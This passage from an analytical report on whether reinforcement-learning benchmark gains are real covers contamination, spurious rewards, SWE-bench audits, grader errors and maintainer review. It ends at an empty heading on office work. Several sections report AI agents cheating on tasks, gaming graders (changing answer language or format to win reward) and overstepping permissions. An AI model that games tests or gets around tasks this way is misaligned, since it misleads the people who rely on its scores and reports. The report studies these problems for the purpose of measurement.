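- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six mathematics tests.
- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between training runs on a coding test was about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7–1.0 for a 7-billion one.
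- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the same fine-tuning recipe gave 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the recipe produced.
- In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method gained 1.8 points with one seed and 0.2 with another.

Small gains can still be real. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO using three seeds at each of two model sizes, and the new method led by 1.9 to 2.4 points every time. But a two-point gain from a single run is weak evidence. Chance can't explain a rise of 20 points averaged over many attempts, so it matters more when comparing training methods than when judging the progress of the whole field. Chance is also as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so it inflates reported progress only if researchers are more likely to publish their lucky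 runs.

### Unequal comparisons

Some comparisons systematically favour the trained model. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts. If the trained model gets 8 attempts and the untrained model gets one, a paper can report a large gain even if training did nothing.

Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches as a recurring pattern. They retested seven trained models with the same grader and the same family of prompts, averaging scores over 32 single attempts per problem. One OpenRS model's AIME 2024 score fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%. But 6 of the 14 retested scores were higher than reported, and the average drop was only about 2 points. The retest compared the trained models' scores, not their gains over the models they started from.

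The scores before training are often the bigger problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most understated how well the untrained model did. In several cases, the untrained model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model. Better prompts and settings would have produced the same improvement without training.

Base models often catch up with trained models when they get many attempts. Tu and colleagues discuss whether this means reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do. Even if so, the trained model can be more useful because it gets the answer right the first time, and a user with no automatic grader can't easily pick out the one correct answer among 16.

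A score can also rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the first and 17.1% for the second. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give credit for any extra guesses that were right. DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions than the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate as well, scoring 34.6% on the questions both attempted, compared with 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

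Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR:

- Give both models the same number of attempts, show how accuracy changes with that number, and use at least three seeds.
- Report how often each model declines to answer, how accurate both are on the questions they both attempted, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model does the grading, check whether different grading prompts change the result.
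- Check for test questions in the training data, and include at least one test that shows no sign of them.

These rules would remove much of the error from comparisons within mathematics or coding. But they don't require a second grader or a test from another domain, so a study could follow all of them and still miss the grader gap and the domain gap.

### Random and wrong rewards

If a score rises because the grader teaches the model to reason correctly, a grader that gives out rewards at random shouldn't help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its MATH500 score started at 49.4% and rose by:

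- 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers
- 24.1 points with rewards for matching answers labelled as incorrect
- 21.4 points with random rewards, given to half of all attempts
- 13.8 points with rewards for putting any answer in the required box.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

A low starting score explains part of this. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. Starting from that score, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. This correction is rough because the two teams tested the models differently, but it makes the random rewards look much less effective.

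Random rewards can still change a model because GRPO limits how much each update changes a token's probability. This limit creates a net push upwards if random updates take a token below 80% of its old probability, and a net push downwards if they take it above 120%. But a token with a probability of 0.85 cannot trigger the downward push, because its probability would have to reach 1.02. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely. The effect mostly disappears for a token with a probability of 0.5, which can cross either limit.

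Training with random rewards thus strengthens existing habits. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also stresses that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is.

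Mislabeled data is a simpler explanation for the results with wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were correct. When they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for using the answer box. A model trained with random integers as the reference answers did even worse and ended below its starting score.

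Ordinary mistakes in training data can also do damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 tasks that ask a model to translate a question into a database query. Models trained on the original tasks had 5–12% lower accuracy than models trained on the corrected ones. Tolerance for errors depends on the model and subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems got worse when 50% of the labels were wrong.

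### Test questions in the pretraining data

Random rewards could also strengthen a model's existing habit of recalling the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the beginning of each test question. One MATH500 question asks: for how many integers *n* greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power? Given only the words before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. It could hardly have worked this out without being given the number.

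Given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test. Predictable wording can explain some completions, since Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME questions from their first 80%, but it can't explain the large difference between the models on MATH500.

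Memory of this kind also affects newer models. Tu and colleagues found that when the last fifth of each question was removed, Qwen3-14B-Base still answered 58.2% of MATH500 questions correctly, but none of the 2025 AIME questions. Two studies of transfer from mathematics training, by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, used this model, so its MATH500 gains are weaker evidence of new mathematical skill than they seemed. Recall may also help explain why chat training raised the MATH500 score of a smaller Qwen3 model in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

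To test rewards without this problem, Wu and colleagues had a program generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Since the correct answers were awkward decimals, close answers earned partial credit. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average score eventually passed its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

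Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. They have strong evidence that Qwen remembers MATH500, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain. Their long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and writing code may help less with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds some support for the memory explanation, since it finds signs of the effect in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. But random and wrong rewards also raised Qwen's LiveMathBench score slightly, so memory may not be the only cause.

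### Old exams and new ones

The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams have the same format, but Qwen2.5 came out before the 2025 exam. The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore allow a comparison of gains on an old exam and a new one:

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
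| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

The first two gains disappear on the new exam, while the last two remain almost completely. The 2025 exam was harder for these models, which may have hidden some small improvements. Memorization could explain part of the difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many of the 2024 questions from partial text. But Qwen2.5-7B had also memorized some of them, and Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, still made large gains on the new exam. Contamination in the starting model therefore doesn't rule out real improvement.

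*MathArena* (2025) compares more than 50 models on recent competitions. Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results would suggest, which the paper attributes to contamination. A search also found close versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems online, so even a new exam may contain some familiar problems. Those 8 were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that contamination can also make real progress look smaller. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 50 of 100 test questions and can solve 20 of the other 50. If training lets it solve 30 of those 50, its score rises from 70 to 80. On a new test of similar difficulty, its score would rise from 40 to 60. The old test overstates the model's ability before and after training but shows only half of the improvement.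 The exposure gain is positive only if training increases the number of test answers the model recalls.

### Gains that survive

The best controlled evidence for lasting gains is the experiment with random arithmetic, because the model could not have memorised the questions, and it surpassed its own best attempts from before training. The 2025 AIME results extend this to competition problems. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on that exam, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Mirage or Method?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and subjects. Unusual methods, such as training on one example or with inaccurate rewards, worked only where the model was already strong, while standard reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks.

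New exams are less useful for the strongest current models, which can come close to full marks on both old and new questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems within four attempts on every benchmark subset that experts had corrected. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) is a stricter test. It uses 68 problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so a model can't succeed by recalling a published solution. AI models had already proved open results by then, but without a common set of problems it was hard to tell which models were best or when they had become able to prove such results.

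Real gains in mathematics don't remove the domain gap. In the earlier example of inflation, 5 of the 55 points gained on benchmarks came from exposure. If fresh tests showed that those 5 points were true improvement too, the true gain on gradable work would rise from 40 points to 45, while the gain on other work would still be 10. Total inflation would fall only from 36 points to 34.5, because most of the 5 points would move from the exposure gain to the domain gap.

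## Audits of benchmark questions and graders

A new mathematics exam can distinguish skill from memorization because its questions are fresh and each final answer is either right or wrong. Coding benchmarks take more work to check because someone has to read each task, its tests and the fixes that models wrote, then decide whether the tests graded those fixes correctly. In 2026, several teams did this for SWE-bench Verified and its successor, and others examined the programs that grade mathematical answers.

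### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the tasks.

The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

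- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. They insisted on some detail of the developer's own fix and so rejected other fixes that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

One task with strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints. The developer's fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An equivalent fix that uses another name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram. A SymPy task has the other common fault. The developer fixed three issues in one function in a single change, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

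OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, slightly above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

### How a model can pass an unfair test

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. A programmer could add the same feature but call the parameter `allow_new`. The feature might work perfectly, but the fix would fail because Python would report an unexpected argument when the tests use `edit_only`.

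GPT-5.2 used the right name. It wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, but the code in the task dates from shortly before that release. The model therefore had information that a developer working on the issue at the time could not have had.

A capable model can pass a fair task whether or not it has seen the solution. But when a strict test requires an arbitrary name, as in this case, a model that remembers the name has a large advantage over an equally skilled model that doesn't. The more such tests a benchmark has, the more its scores depend on whether models have seen the solutions.

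The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. This figure only roughly indicates the gain from exposure, since a model can sometimes guess a name or infer it from nearby code. Memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

OpenAI then tested for exposure directly. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details of the task or its solution. GPT-5 had access to the solution, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini gave details of both when given only a task's identification number, and Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix after seeing a short piece of the description, but this example is weaker because that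 text already indicated what the fix should do.

OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the audit shows that models had seen test material but not how much this raised their scores. Similar questioning about SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI used these two counts to estimate that about 30%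 of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because of them.

The 80.3% score corresponds to 587 passed tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the model passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and passes on those are unsurprising. At least 36 other passes were on tasks with different main faults, such as a strict test or a misleading description. On these, the model must have guessed, inferred or remembered the missing detail.

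In October 2026 a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI audits had flagged. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. When a test depended on an unstated detail, the engineers added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original version, then had to solve the task from the new instructions.

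The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. In one of the repaired tasks, a program has to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name `Sample`, but agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`. No system had solved this task before the repair. Dan and colleagues tried five systems afterwards, and all five solved it.

Dan and colleagues can't rule out that models memorised some solutions in training, because the public fixes are older than the models. But memorisation is a poor explanation for the Mac task, because a model that had memorised the fix would have used the expected name and passed the original version. At least some of the late failures on SWE-Bench Pro therefore came from bad instructions, and the original scores understated what the models could do.

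### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

The repairs give an unusually complete count of faults in one benchmark:

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
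| Tests miss part of the task | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56, but these counts don't show that scores were too low overall. Many of the grading repairs only reduced the number of tests to run and may never have changed a verdict. A single leak can also affect scores more than many small faults. Dan and colleagues report that after another team blocked access to leaked solutions in its own repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, one model failed 186 tasks that it had previously passed and passed only 15 that it had previously failed.

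The way auditors choose tasks also affects which faults they find. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient mostly turn up among tasks that models pass, which auditors have no obvious reason to recheck.

Two studies of SWE-bench Verified measured the two kinds of error separately. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for overly strict tests by having Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, both models classified the tests as too strict. On tasks that human reviewers had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

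The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. This doesn't prove that the tests were unfair, because the flagged tasks might be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed, and 61% passed. For comparison, they made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes then passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong fixes that passed only because the tests were weaker. If all of the 61% were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

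The best evidence on lenient tests comes from *SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a way to strengthen a benchmark. The method first adds tests for code that the original tests never reach. It then generates plausible but wrong fixes and writes tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed. But strengthening tests can create new faults. *SWE-ABS* reports that the added tests were tied to the developer's own fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to be revised or removed before the main evaluation.

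These results allow a rough combined correction. The 11,041 fixes came from 30 leading submissions, which passed an average of 368 tasks each. Stronger tests would remove 73 of those passes, and looser tests would add at most about 45. If the two groups of submissions are comparable, the corrected score would be about 28 tasks, or 6 points, lower. The reduction would be larger if some of the 45 are wrong fixes, and smaller if *SWE-ABS* still rejects some correct fixes.

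A correction of this size would change the ranking of models more than the overall rise in scores. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank, some by as many as 10 places. But most of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified also passed the stronger tests, so lenient tests can't account for most of the rise.

Both studies corrected scores at one point in time. The earlier arithmetic on graders showed that constant error rates make progress look smaller, so the grader gap depends on whether the rates changed. Finding out how much of the 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro was real would require running the older models on the repaired tasks too.

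Other benchmarks have similar faults. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well Terminal-Bench 2's tests covered its tasks. Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating. The blogger agreed about ten, judged two to be fine and felt unqualified to assess three. One task asks for a pattern that finds internet addresses in a log file. The official solution accepts some addresses that the instructions exclude, and no test checks for them. These faults remained after the benchmark's creators had put each task through an average of three hours of human review.

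Answer keys can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, researchers at FutureHouse found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer gets no credit.

### Errors in the programs that mark mathematics

Marking mathematical answers is simpler than testing software, and the programs that do it make different mistakes from software tests. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer in mathematics, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Language models used as graders tend instead to accept wrong answers. On MATH500, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based program accepted none.

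In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined more closely the correct answers that rule-based programs reject. Xin automatically rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is an error, so no human has to settle disputes. Xin tested four common graders on these rewrites and on others that did change the meaning, collecting 307,420 verdicts in total.

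The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, had the lowest rate when configured for plain expressions, but accepted 79.9% in its default configuration. The two configurations disagreed on about half of the answers, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. For example, it accepted ½ in standard mathematical markup but rejected the same markup with a full stop after it. Another grader never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the inputs.

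That same grader had a more serious fault in the other direction. It treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough relative to their size:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

This rule makes sense for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. If the reference is 9,999, the allowed error is 0.9999, so an answer of 10,000 fails. If the reference is 10,000, the allowed error is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For a reference of 250,000, an answer could be off by 25 and still pass. In Xin's test, the grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or higher.

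The fault's effect depends on the benchmark. It can't affect AIME scores, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It could badly distort scores on a benchmark with many large counting problems. Xin didn't estimate the effect on any model's score, because real models don't produce the rewritten forms as often as the test did. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct measurement, in which the method of extracting the final answer changed scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

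Even a proof checker's verdict can be misleading, because the checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that found some statements too empty to test anything, which raise scores, and others that nobody could prove, which lower them.

### The same error in training and in testing

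Graders like those in Xin's study calculate both training rewards and benchmark scores, so one error can distort both.

Even an overly strict grader can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, but the grader rejects 12 of its correct answers because they end with a full stop. The model scores 48. During training with the same grader, answers without the full stop earn more reward, so the model learns to leave it out. Its score rises to 60, although it solves no more problems than before.

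The numbers are invented, but models do adapt to graders in this way. Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to put answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. In another experiment, a grader rejected correct answers in English, and the model began answering in Chinese. Learning a format is harmless and sometimes useful, but it doesn't make a model better at mathematics.

In coding, training sets and benchmarks share faults even when they have no tasks in common, because the tests in both come from the history of software projects. A developer usually writes a test to confirm one particular fix, without trying to make it accept every good solution or reject every bad one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched for wrong fixes that pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench Verified and for at least 25.0% of those from the training set R2E-Gym.

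The tests in the training set SWE-Gym also reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes an audit in which two families of language models concluded that the tests would reject some correct fixes in 82% of the tasks that an earlier audit had marked as suspect, and in 37% of the others. The team also found wrong fixes that passed, and wrote 493 additional tests for 143 tasks to exclude them. When two people checked 15 of the supposedly wrong fixes, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were, so the AI auditors overstated this problem somewhat.

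A model trained on tasks like these gets rewards for some bad fixes and none for some good ones. It could learn to write fixes that resemble what developers usually write, down to the choice of names, which would also raise its SWE-bench score. But a shared fault doesn't always cause harm. In the earlier experiment with MBPP's short programming tasks, training on weak tests raised the reward without making wrong passes more common.

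Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training with an automatic grader is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. They propose checking some of the answers independently and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of correct answers.

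### How often agents cheat

Some wrong passes are accidents, as when an agent writes an incomplete fix and the tests miss the flaw. In other cases, the agent gets around the task instead of doing it. The AI safety company Gray Swan measures this behaviour with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. It keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

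Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from one company can also differ widely. OpenAI also trains its models with automatic graders, so the low rates suggest that this method doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating.

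These percentages can't be converted into benchmark points, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating and also counts runs in which an agent oversteps its permissions without fooling any grader. A model that often cheats may also be able to do the work honestly. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Dan and colleagues had closed the known ways of passing without a real solution. But it solved only 58.8% of the 51 hardest tasks, compared with 98.0% for the best system.

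### Where a fault comes from

An audit can show that a test is unfair, that a model knows a solution or that an agent cheats, but not whether the model learned the behaviour from a faulty grader in training, because laboratories don't disclose what they train on. GPT-5.2 may have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, from a training task built on the same code or from a copy of the benchmark. The model's output looks the same in each case, though the remedies differ.

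It is equally uncertain where a model's cheating comes from. A model may learn to cheat from flawed training environments, or from another model whose work it imitated. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models imitated worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. An outsider who tested those two models could easily have blamed the grader alone.

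To trace a fault to its source, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with the original grader and another with a repaired grader, then test both with a third grader. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no training studies of graders for agent tasks. Outsiders could run this comparison on an open model, using the original and repaired versions of SWE-Gym. Only the laboratories have the data and access to run it on the leading commercial models.

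## Human review of work that automatic graders passed

A project's maintainers, the people who decide which code changes to accept, may reject a change that passes every test. They also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. Asking maintainers to review changes that passed the tests is therefore a direct way to find out what an automatic grader misses.

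### METR's study of SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, staff at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The tasks were large, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average.

In March 2026 METR published a bigger study with outside reviewers and smaller tasks, whose human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Models' automatic scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set, so the sample isn't unusually easy or hard.

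The AI-written changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these changes on GitHub, much as they would review any contribution. The automatic grader had passed 265 of them and failed 31. METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged into their code, and didn't tell the reviewers who had written each change. Reviewers accepted each change or asked for more work, gave a reason and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable.

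Some of the rules helped the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' changes and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, although a maintainer would normally request them.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treats this figure as a measure of how noisy review is and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. Changes that failed the tests count as rejected.

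After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, these differences imply that the models averaged about 57.6% on the automatic grader and 22.7% with the maintainers, or 33.4% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes.

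METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automatic grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are similar in length and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

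### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed

The reviewers sorted most rejections into three groups. Some changes didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for instance too long or out of line with the project's standards. The first two groups are mistakes that the tests missed. SWE-bench's tests weren't designed to measure how well code is written, which makes it an unmeasured part of the job in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms.

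Reviewers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but its acceptance rate hardly improved because reviewers rejected many of its changes for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models, even though it passed the tests almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 61 passes to 63.

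Better tests would probably remove only part of the difference. *SWE-ABS* used stronger tests and rejected about 20% of the fixes that had originally passed, while the maintainers rejected about 42% after adjustment. The two studies looked at different fixes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even much better tests would miss roughly half of what the maintainers objected to.

METR thinks the gap makes one of its earlier results slightly less surprising. In early 2025 it found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. If many changes that pass still need rework, a developer can lose the time the model saved.

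### Is the gap growing?

A constant 24-point difference would make every model look better than it is, but it wouldn't exaggerate progress. The size of the grader gap therefore depends on whether the difference grew.

METR fitted straight lines through the five models' results, ordered by release date. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together give a rise of about 28 points a year for the automatic score and about 18 for adjusted acceptance. About a third of the measured gain would then come from the widening gap between the two. But the 95% range for the 9.6 points runs from about −1 to 20, so the data are also compatible with no widening.

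The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of models and projects:

| Changes included | Average gap in points (standard error) | Widening in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, without adjustment for the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models of their day only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
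| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

An analysis limited to leading models excludes GPT-5, which came late in the period and did badly with the maintainers, so including it makes the gap appear to widen faster. Without GPT-5, the estimated change in the gap ranges from about −20 to 28 points a year, which is too wide to be useful. In scikit-learn the gap seems to have narrowed, though that estimate is also compatible with no change. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a difference between those projects may reflect the two reviewers' standards.

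The standard errors are also too small, because they cover chance in the pass rates but not the possibility that five other models would have given a different line. METR calls the trend weak evidence, which seems right. The average gap is much better established, since it appears in all three projects.

Even if the gap did widen, the models may not have been learning to exploit tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 32% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 66%. If maintainers always accepted 58% of the changes that pass, the study's adjusted average, the gap would grow from 13 points (42% of 32) to 28 points (42% of 66) in about 15 months. That is around 11 points a year, close to the measured 9.6. The results are therefore consistent with models passing more tasks while a steady share of their passing solutions isn't good enough to merge.

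The share of unacceptable changes that pass the tests is higher for the newer model, so the earlier arithmetic, in which constant error rates made progress look smaller, doesn't apply here. Out of 100 changes by the older model, about 81 would be unacceptable, and 13 of those (16%) would pass. For the newer model, about 62 would be unacceptable, and 28 of those (45%) would pass. More of the newer model's unacceptable changes work well enough to pass the tests but have some other fault.

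The gap also can't widen forever. If maintainers still accepted 58% of passing changes from the model that scored 80.9%, they would accept about 47% of its changes overall. From there the automatic score could rise by at most 19 points, while acceptance could rise by 53, so a model that learned to write cleaner code could make real progress with little change in its benchmark score. Something like this may already have happened between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of passes rose only from 60 to 63, but the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions went from about 4 minutes to 8. Estimates this short are noisy, but they illustrate how the grader gap between two models can be negative.

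### Grading office work by hand

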